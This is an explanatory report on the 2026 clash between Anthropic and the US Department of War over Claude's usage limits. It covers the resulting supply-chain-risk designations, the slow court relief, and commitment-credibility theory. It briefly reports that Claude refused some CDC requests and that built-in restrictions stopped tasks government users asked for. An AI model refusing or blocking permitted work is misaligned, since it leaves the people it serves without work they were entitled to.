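# Late court relief and the credibility of AI companies' safety commitments under government pressure

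## What makes a company's safety promise credible, and what counts as coercion?

AI companies often promise to limit how they build their systems or what customers may do with them. A government that objects to such a promise can penalise the company within hours, while a court may need weeks to suspend the penalty and months to rule on it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, publicly refused to let the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The next day the President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In late March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended these measures in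 its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, but delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal. Would another company that watched this keep a similar promise, and should anyone believe a company that says it would?

### Promises that cost something

A safety commitment is a company's public or contractual promise to limit how it builds its AI or how others use it, which the company keeps even when that costs money. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department ruled out the two uses from the start. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and cannot directly see how the Department uses the model. Anthropic does control whether it signs a contract, so in practice its commitment is to refuse to supply Claude under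 a contract that lacks those terms. Outsiders can check whether it refuses.

Other commitments are published policies, such as a developer's statement that it will pause work on a model if tests reveal dangerous abilities it cannot yet contain. No customer has signed such a policy, and the developer can change it by publishing a new version.

The credibility of a commitment is how likely informed outsiders think the company is to keep it when doing so harms the company's interests. Outsiders learn very little from a promise that is easy to keep. For most of 2025, the two limits did Anthropic no visible harm. While they were in force, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. An observer that summer could not have told whether Anthropic would defend its limits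 or drop them at the first objection, since it would have behaved the same way in either case. In the autumn, the Department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and kept two. Outsiders could then see that Anthropic would negotiate most of its limits but not those two, at least under the pressure the Department had applied so far.

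### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company may mean its promise and still break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, using examples from public policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses in a flood plain and announces that it will put up no dams or levees there. People who believed the announcement would stay away. But people expect that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's better choice, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem, because the prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, it would be more efficient to let everyone copy it.

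This is the problem of time inconsistency, in which keeping a promise may not be the best choice later, even if making it was. The two economists received the 2004 Nobel Prize partly for their work on this problem.

The mathematics is short. In a two-period version, people make their early decisions, *x*₁, in the light of the policy they expect later, *π*₂. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is already fixed, so the policymaker weighs only what *π*₂ will do from then on. Someone choosing *π*₂ in advance would count one more term:

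(effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of a change in *x*₁ on the final result)

The later choice leaves that term out. The two choices agree only if one of its factors is zero, meaning either that people's early decisions do not depend on what they expect, or that those decisions do not affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who considers the entire future, so the disagreement does not come from short-sightedness. It arises because the policymaker has no reason to weigh an effect that is already in the past.

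An AI company can end up in a similar position. It benefits from its promise early, when engineers join because of it and customers trust the company. If a large customer later demands that the company drop the promise, it already has some of those benefits, while the harm from refusing is still to come. The comparison is loose in two respects. First, a company that wants people to believe its next promise has a reason to keep this one. Second, the policymaker in the flood plain example gives in without outside pressure, whereas a company under government pressure faces the original temptation plus a new one, because someone else has made the promise harder to keep since the company made it.

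### Tying one's own hands

The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made before the temptation arises that penalises breaking the promise or makes it impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to his account of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it started with the thought that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

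Suppose a buyer values a used car at $10,000 and the seller would accept anything above $6,000, so any price in between suits both. Before they negotiate, the buyer signs a contract with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $6,500. If the seller then asks for $8,000, accepting would leave the buyer $3,000 worse off than having no deal ($10,000 of car, less $8,000, less the $5,000 forfeit). The buyer will therefore walk away, and a seller who knows about the contract does better to take $6,500. The contract gets the buyer a lower price by making the buyer unable to give way. It would not have worked if the seller had never heard of it, or had expected the third party to waive the forfeit. If the seller had signed a similar contract promising never to go below $8,000, there would be no sale at all.

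AI companies mostly have weaker devices than this, such as publicity. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declared on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted, he made a later retreat embarrassing in front of staff and customers. Room for exceptions makes a promise less credible, because it gives others a reason to keep asking for them. The Department's negotiator told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic had suggested the Department could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits.

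The Department had also limited its own room to compromise. A memorandum Hegseth issued on 9 January required an "any lawful use" clause in every departmental contract for AI services, which made it harder to grant one supplier an exception. Once both sides had committed themselves in public, a breakdown was likely even if both were acting in good faith.

### Walking away and coercion

The worst the car seller can do is keep the car. This is hard bargaining, where each side may refuse the deal and threatens to do so. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in March that everyone agreed the Department could stop using Claude and find a supplier with fewer conditions. Amodei had offered to help with the handover. An analysis in Lawfare likewise pointed out that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a vendor.

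Coercion means threatening someone with a loss beyond losing the deal, to make them change course. Suppose the car seller can do $4,000 of damage to a buyer who walks away, perhaps by turning the local garages against them. Walking away now costs $4,000 and giving in costs $3,000, so the buyer pays both the $8,000 and the forfeit. The commitment device hasn't changed, but it is too small to offset the new threat. If the buyer could count on a judge to stop the damage after the first $1,000, walking away would again be the better choice.

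The ultimatum that Hegseth gave Anthropic on 24 February fits this definition. If the company did not accept "all lawful uses" within three days, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude that supplier. The Department would also keep Anthropic from working with any other agency or with anyone affiliated with the Department. The measures that followed affected much more than one customer's contract. The court gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

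Coercion in this sense is not always unlawful, or even wrong. Governments threaten fines to make people obey the law, for example. The government has a serious argument that much of what it did was ordinary purchasing. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that argument for one of the two designations in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Department considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. It added that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. On this account, the Department was keeping an unreliable component out of its own systems, and had much the same reason to do so whether the component came directly from Anthropic or through a subcontractor.

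According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the one dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the statute more narrowly. In her view, a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the sort of risk that justifies a blacklisting. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the parallel designation and the wider bans, and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

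The two courts applied different statutes to partly different measures, and neither had to decide where bargaining becomes coercion. The best guide is how far the company's loss extends beyond the deal. Removing Claude from the Department's own systems mostly just ends the deal. Forbidding contractors to buy Claude for unrelated commercial work goes further, and the government's lawyer could not name a statute that allowed it.

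### Penalties, court orders and delay

All these measures were administrative penalties, which are losses that an executive agency or official imposes without a prior court ruling. A company that suffers one can ask for interim relief, a court order that suspends the penalty while the case is undecided. The two main forms are a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the measure, and a stay pending review, which suspends the agency's decision itself. Final relief is what a court orders after deciding the case, such as annulling the penalty or forbidding officials to repeat it.

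Whether a company gets interim relief depends partly on whether it faces irreparable harm, which is harm that a later judgment could not remedy. A cancelled contract does not count if the company can collect the money afterwards. Anthropic had no way to recover its losses from the government, and both the San Francisco court and the D.C. Circuit accepted that at least some of them were irreparable. The San Francisco court granted an injunction, but the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military supply during an active conflict.

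Delay is the time from when a penalty starts to cause harm until a court order stops it. A penalty may cause harm before it has legal force, or without ever having any. In March the government's lawyer conceded to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then law firms had already told government contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns.

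Relief in the San Francisco case came about five weeks after 27 February. The Washington case has no comparable figure, because the appeals court did not suspend the designation and later upheld it. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. If the designation is lawful, Anthropic was not owed relief, so relief was not late. A company deciding whether to hold out cannot know whether relief will come after a delay or not at all.

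### The claim and where it can fail

The claim that late remedies weaken safety commitments has three steps:

1. Delay raises the cost of holding out against a penalty.
2. Because holding out costs more, fewer companies do it.
3. Because fewer companies hold out, informed outsiders believe such promises less.

Each step is plausible, and each can fail.

A longer wait for court relief hurts a company only if the penalty takes more from it than the refusal brings in. The D.C. Circuit pointed to signs that Anthropic had profited from refusing: its app had risen to second place in the App Store, and Amodei had said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. The judges also saw potentially significant losses. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic's finance chief had projected that the measures could reduce 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions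 and several billion dollars. A supplier unknown to the public might suffer similar losses without gaining the publicity.

A higher cost may also fail to change what a company does. Anthropic refused before any court had acted, and it knew what the Department was threatening. Other companies may drop their limits just to keep a contract, however quickly the courts act. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Delay can change the decision only of companies that would put up with five weeks of losses but not a year of them. We can't tell from one dispute how many such companies there are.

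It is hard to predict how slow courts will affect trust in companies' safety promises. When delays increase the harm a company suffers for keeping a promise, keeping it anyway is better evidence of the company's resolve than it would be if courts acted quickly. People may then trust that company more and its untested rivals less. Outsiders who never put much faith in such promises have little trust to lose.

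## What did the US government do to Anthropic, and how quickly did the courts respond?

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Department of War moved to Claude Gov, models Anthropic built for national security work. That July, the Department signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody in the Department had identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

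The disagreement grew out of talks in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". From 4 December Amodei traded emails and draft clauses with the Department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans.

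Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum on 9 January, while these exchanges continued. Both sides were also speaking publicly by then. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or face the designation and the wider exclusion.

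Hegseth warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the two usage limits. This Korean War-era law lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

The threatened designation would leave Anthropic free to keep its promise but penalize it for doing so. The threatened order under the Defense Production Act, if the courts let it stand, would force Anthropic to supply Claude regardless of its promise, so outsiders would learn nothing about the company's resolve.

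The threats also seemed inconsistent, since one treated Claude as too risky to buy and the other as too important to lose. The San Francisco court counted this against the government. The two threats can be reconciled, though, because the more an army depends on a tool, the more it has to fear from a supplier that might withhold it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

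### 27 February and the week after

President Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. The ban on federal use was immediate, but he gave the Department and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

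A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said that the company would have to keep serving the Department for up to six months and that the decision was final.

Agencies began to comply that afternoon. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI tools to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using Claude. That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. By the following Tuesday, the Treasury had announced it was dropping Anthropic, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had told its teams to pause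 work that used Anthropic's AI.

The formal justification came later. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth's two designations, one under section 3252 and the other under section 4713, are dated 3 March. Both designations reached Anthropic on 4 March and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the notice under section 4713 gave no supporting facts, and the Department did not supply any until 19 March, ten days after the company sued.

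Negotiations had continued throughout. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The two designations arrived later that day. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all departmental systems.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it hard to believe that Michael would write such an email to a company he considered a hostile threat. The government's lawyers argued that officials would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if they had wanted to punish the company for them. Either way, Michael was bargaining over the two limits while the bans were in place, and each day without a court order added to the pressure on Anthropic to sign.

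### The Department's reasons

The Department wanted control over its own operations. The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, restated that position when the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. In a post that appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he wrote that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" to build them into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the President and the Department.

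Michael's memorandum went further and accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. His evidence was the company's suggestion that the Department could call it to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denied ever seeking such a role. A power to grant exceptions to two rules is much narrower than a veto over operations, though the difference may matter little to an officer who needs an exception during an operation.

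The Department also distrusted Anthropic because the company could alter its model. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in May, the Department was still worried that the company might cut off Claude because of the company's "ideological" views.

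Anthropic answered much of this with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Once a contractor installs Claude on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. The installed model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

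The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might build its own moral and political judgments into a new version of Claude before handing it over. This concern is harder to dismiss. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A buyer who disagrees with how the company applies those principles has some reason to wonder what the next version will refuse to do. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it.

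The government cited two incidents to explain this distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. That model has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other incident involved a military operation overseas. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in the operation, which left the Department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The evidence in the San Francisco case was thinner. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and the record didn't show what the executive was worried about. Before the penalties began, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation.

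In June the President addressed the same worry with a general rule. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum required AI vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. Such a rule protects against an open withdrawal of service without singling out one company, but it gives less protection to a customer who suspects the supplier of making hidden changes.

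The courts also disagreed about what had set off the penalties. The appeals judges in Washington called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the section 4713 designation, in the April order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The San Francisco court attributed the penalties to the company's public criticism. Michael's memorandum partly supports both explanations. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

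If the refusal was enough, any other supplier that holds to similar limits can expect similar treatment. If the publicity mattered more, a company might keep its limits with less risk of such treatment by staying quiet, but it would give up the public stand that makes a later retreat embarrassing.

### What Anthropic lost before a court stepped in

In its March order, the San Francisco court summarised sworn statements by Anthropic's executives about the damage. Three deals that were close to signing collapsed. Together they were worth more than $180 million, nearly the maximum value of the Department's contract. Three customers that were government contractors ended their agreements, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic also received inquiries from more than a hundred worried business customers, as well as requests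 for shorter contracts and the right to leave at any time.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the bans could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them.

These figures come from the company's own executives, who had a strong incentive to show the court serious harm. The judge found them concrete enough to act on. The lost deals are better evidence than the forecast because they had already happened, although a deal's value is not the same as its profit. Nobody can test the forecast, because it assumed the measures would stay in force all year, and the court suspended most of them in early April.

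Some of this damage came from the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. At the hearing on 24 March, 25 days after Hegseth's post, the government's lawyer conceded that the ban had no legal effect. He said the Department did not intend to drop contractors for dealing with Anthropic outside their military work. When the judge asked why Hegseth had made the statement, the lawyer said he didn't know.

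Even the section 3252 designation was narrower than many customers feared. The lawyer agreed that a contractor with an ordinary licence could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. Trade associations had told the court that their members did not know whether the Department would reject products that already contained code written by Claude.

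Contractors had little reason to wait for an answer. Most could replace Claude with another company's model, while losing their military work might ruin them, so even a small chance that Hegseth meant what he wrote was reason to drop Claude. The government also refused to give the court a binding promise that it would not enforce the ban. An injunction on the tenth day might have saved some of the deals, but law firms were already advising clients to prepare alternatives, and only a court that acted within hours could have ruled before that advice went out.

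### Two courts and two timetables

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the designations were made under statutes that require challenges to be filed in different courts. The table counts days from 27 February.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 February | The President and Hegseth announce the bans, and agencies begin to cut access |
| 5 | 4 March | Anthropic receives both designations, dated 3 March |
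| 10 | 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 27 | 26 March | The San Francisco court grants a preliminary injunction, with a seven-day hold |
| 34 | 2 April | The injunction comes into force |
| 40 | 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 181 | 27 August | The San Francisco court gives its final ruling, mostly for Anthropic |
| 210 | 25 September | A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |
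| 228 | 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The San Francisco court was considering the request for only half of the 34 days before the injunction took effect. Anthropic took ten days to sue, although it had received the formal designations only five days before suing. The hold on the injunction, which Anthropic did not oppose, added another seven days. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked the higher court for the emergency order that the hold was meant to give it time to seek.

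Written arguments, evidence and a hearing took up the remaining 17 days. The judge could have considered a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure for cases that cannot wait that long, but preferred to give the government time to respond and build a fuller record. The government replied on 17 March, Anthropic answered on 20 March, and the judge ruled two days after the hearing.

The injunction suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Department to use Claude or affect the section 4713 designation, which Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend. The court refused four weeks later. That designation stayed in force while the wider government ban remained blocked in California, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)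 explained. Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies again, but the Department could still exclude the company from contracts and subcontracts for its information systems.

The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite the case and held the hearing on 19 May, less than six weeks after refusing the stay. It then took more than four months to rule, and the decision came 200 days after Anthropic sued. Events after the hearing help explain the delay. Two days after it, the judges asked both sides for more written argument. In early June the Department reconsidered the designation and confirmed it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Later that month the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first and ordered another round of briefs, which lasted until 3 August.

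The San Francisco litigation is also unresolved. The government's appeal of the preliminary injunction was paused at both sides' request while they waited for the ruling in Washington.

Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the panel had let the Department act without first hearing from the company and had overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and the judges could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

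The Department started moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the outcome. Constantin reported that in September the Department's chief technology officer said about 90% of that work had already moved, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

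## Why can a penalty take effect before a court has looked at it?

American officials don't need a judge's permission to stop buying from a company. An agency's decision normally takes effect when the agency chooses, and it stays in force until the agency withdraws it or a court suspends or annuls it. No court reviews the decision unless someone sues. Until then, the company's only protection is the procedure the agency has to follow.

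### Ordinary debarment

The government usually shuts a supplier out of its work by debarring it under subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. An official who wants to debar a company, for fraud or for repeatedly failing to perform its contracts, sends it a notice with the reasons, and the company has 30 days to reply. If the reply raises a real dispute about important facts, and no court has already ruled against the company on them, the company gets a hearing where it can call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the regulation permits exclusion only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment".

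Once an agency proposes to debar a company, the company normally can't win new federal contracts, so it argues its case while already shut out. An agency can also suspend a company without advance notice if it has adequate evidence of serious misconduct and needs to act immediately. The company then has 30 days to respond. Unless the government starts legal proceedings, it must lift the suspension after 12 months, or 18 if a senior Justice Department official asks for more time. Existing contracts can usually continue during a suspension or a proposed debarment.

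Contractors ordinarily get notice before a final debarment, but not before the exclusion that begins when debarment is proposed. Anthropic was therefore only partly right when it told the D.C. Circuit that contractors facing exclusion ordinarily get notice before they lose anything. The ordinary procedure would still have given Anthropic a statement of reasons at the start, a hearing on disputed facts and probably an end date.

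### Two statutes for supply-chain risk

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it feared that the globalisation of the technology industry had left the Department's networks open to attack. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one that commanders use to direct troops. The Secretary can keep a risky supplier out of contracts for these systems and stop contractors from using it as a subcontractor on them. Before doing so, the Secretary has to:

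1. consult the relevant purchasing officials;
2. find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. notify congressional committees, with a summary of the risk and of the alternatives the Department considered.

The Department's own rules add a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Nobody has to warn the supplier or hear its side.

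The Secretary may also keep the reasons secret after finding that disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. In that case, section 3252 bars review by any federal court or by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein doubted that this would keep Anthropic out of court, because the bar might cover only the decision to withhold information and because Hegseth had made his reasons public. The government later filed its entire record publicly, and the San Francisco court reviewed the designation. If the Department did keep its reasons secret, a supplier might first have to litigate over whether it could sue.

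Section 4713, which dates from 2018, applies to executive agencies generally and normally gives the supplier more protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, the agency's heads of purchasing and information technology must jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the supplier and discloses as much of the basis for the recommendation as security allows. The supplier has 30 days to argue against it. The agency head can make the written findings, which again cover necessity and less intrusive measures, only after that. The agency must keep the notice confidential until it decides, so the supplier can make its case before customers hear about the accusation.

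The agency may exclude a supplier before notifying it if the agency's head determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must then give notice "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency, consider any reply promptly and change its decision if appropriate. Congress must be told of the exclusion within seven days, but the agency has no fixed deadline for notifying the supplier or answering its reply. Hegseth used this emergency exception against Anthropic. The Department finished reconsidering the designation only in June, three months after it took effect.

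| | Ordinary debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the supplier | Notice with reasons, but new contracts stop at once | None required | Notice before the decision, or afterwards if urgent |
| Chance to reply | 30 days, plus a hearing on disputed facts | None required | 30 days, which may begin after the exclusion |
| Duration | Usually three years at most | No set limit | No set limit, but the agency reviews it every year |
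| Where to sue | Federal district court | Federal district court, though perhaps not if the reasons are secret | Only the D.C. Circuit |

### Why Congress allowed agencies to act first

Congress passed the 2018 law with particular suppliers in mind, which Anthropic's brief lists as Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. If an agency discovered that a supplier had hidden a way into its network, a supplier given 30 days' notice could copy data, destroy the evidence or shut the system down. The notice might also reveal to a foreign intelligence service how American officials had found the flaw. A public lawsuit before the exclusion would make both problems worse.

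Courts apply similar reasoning under the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. A company has a right to be considered for government contracts, though not to receive one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that due process applies when the government both removes that right and damages the company's reputation. It relied partly on a 1971 Supreme Court case about public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and banned anyone from selling them alcohol.

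Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before a penalty takes effect. The government may act first when there is real urgency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Otherwise, officials must first disclose their unclassified evidence and let the organisation respond, at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Department had publicly labelled a Chinese military company.

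The government had little need for surprise in Anthropic's case, since Hegseth had announced the penalty in advance and the military planned to keep using Claude for months. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and kept quiet. The government's better argument is that a commander may urgently need to stop relying on a distrusted supplier, even if the supplier has been warned. That is a reason to start replacing Claude quickly, but a weaker reason to withhold the accusations from Anthropic, which could have answered the claim about backdoor access within days.

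The San Francisco court held that Anthropic should have received notice first. For the section 4713 designation, the D.C. Circuit found it enough that the Department gave notice promptly and then let the company contest the exclusion. Under that approach, an official's mistake may keep a supplier excluded until the agency has considered the supplier's reply.

### Finding something to challenge

A company that challenges an agency in federal district court usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows suits only against final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. This stops companies from suing over every draft or passing remark, but officials can do a lot of damage before they make a final decision.

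The government argued that Hegseth's post banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic was not a final decision that a court could review, because he plainly had no power to issue such a ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, because otherwise nobody could sue over the decisions that most exceed an official's authority. The judge cited a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit treated an environmental agency's press release as a binding rule. But the judge found it a "close call" whether the post's instruction to designate Anthropic was final by itself. This mattered little because the formal letters arrived five days later. If they had taken months, Anthropic might have been unable to challenge the designation in the meantime.

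Section 1327, also in Title 41 of the U.S. Code, gives a supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit for review of a section 4713 exclusion. No other court can review the exclusion, except the Supreme Court on a later appeal. Skipping the district courts can save time. The judges work from the record of what the official relied on, and they may read classified parts that the supplier never sees. But the supplier can't look for a faster court, and a supplier designated under both statutes has to win two cases to be free of both.

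Section 1327 also rules out bid protests, the ordinary way to challenge a contract award. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests* explains that a company protesting to the agency or the GAO generally gets an automatic stay, without having to persuade a judge. The stay prevents the agency from awarding or carrying out the disputed contract while the protest is pending. A protest would have held up one contract at most and would not have lifted a ban across the Department. Still, Congress has built a pause into purchasing law when delay seemed acceptable.

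Another dispute concerned when a supplier can go to the D.C. Circuit at all. It can petition against a "covered procurement action", which means one of four steps:

- excluding the supplier because it fails a qualification requirement meant to reduce supply-chain risk;
- excluding it because of a poor rating for that risk;
- finding that the risk makes it an irresponsible supplier;
- keeping it out of a subcontract.

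The step counts only if it happens "in the course of conducting a covered procurement", which is roughly a technology purchase where supply-chain risk is one of the conditions. A designation comes before any such purchase. On a strict reading, the Secretary could label a company a risk, and the company would have to wait to sue until an official excluded it from a particular contract. Meanwhile, section 1327 might keep it out of every other court.

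In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address this problem. Anthropic answered that the notice it received had announced "all" covered actions in "all" covered procurements, effective immediately, and that the Department had already cancelled the $200 million agreement. The problem did not keep Anthropic out of court, since the judges decided the merits in September. A more cautiously worded notice could leave another supplier with less to challenge.

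The government also suggested that section 1327 gives the court no power to suspend an exclusion while it considers the case. The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for other reasons and left that question open. If the government is right, a supplier with an overwhelming case must still wait for the final ruling, which can take months even on an expedited schedule.

### Obey, or risk ruin

The Supreme Court has long worried about people who can test an order only by disobeying it. In 1907 Minnesota cut the rates railways could charge. The penalties for charging more were so severe that no railway could reasonably risk breaking the law to test it. Under the passenger law, an employee who overcharged could go to prison for up to five years. Shareholders sued, and a federal court ordered the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the freight rates. He tried to enforce them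 the next day, and the court held him in contempt.

The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Ex parte Young* (1908). It held that penalties heavy enough to deter a company from going to court are unconstitutional, even if the rates are fair. It also confirmed that federal courts can bar a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. A railway could therefore have its case heard without first breaking the law and waiting to be prosecuted.

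*Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) extended early review to federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration had ordered drug makers to print a medicine's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label or in an advertisement. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone. The government said they should wait. The Court asked whether the issue was ready for a judge to decide and how much hardship waiting would cause. It let the companies sue because the issue was purely legal and because they otherwise had to either replace their labels and advertising at great expense or risk prosecution, seizure of their drugs and a loss of public trust.

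The Court added that suing does not itself suspend a rule, and that a judge might refuse to suspend one if delay would endanger public health. On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, it made cosmetics companies wait to challenge a rule on factory inspections. The Court reasoned that a company that turned an inspector away would at most lose a certification service, and could then challenge that loss promptly. This reasoning assumes that a temporary administrative penalty does little harm if review is quick, but the three deals Anthropic lost in the first weeks of its penalty suggest that this is not always true.

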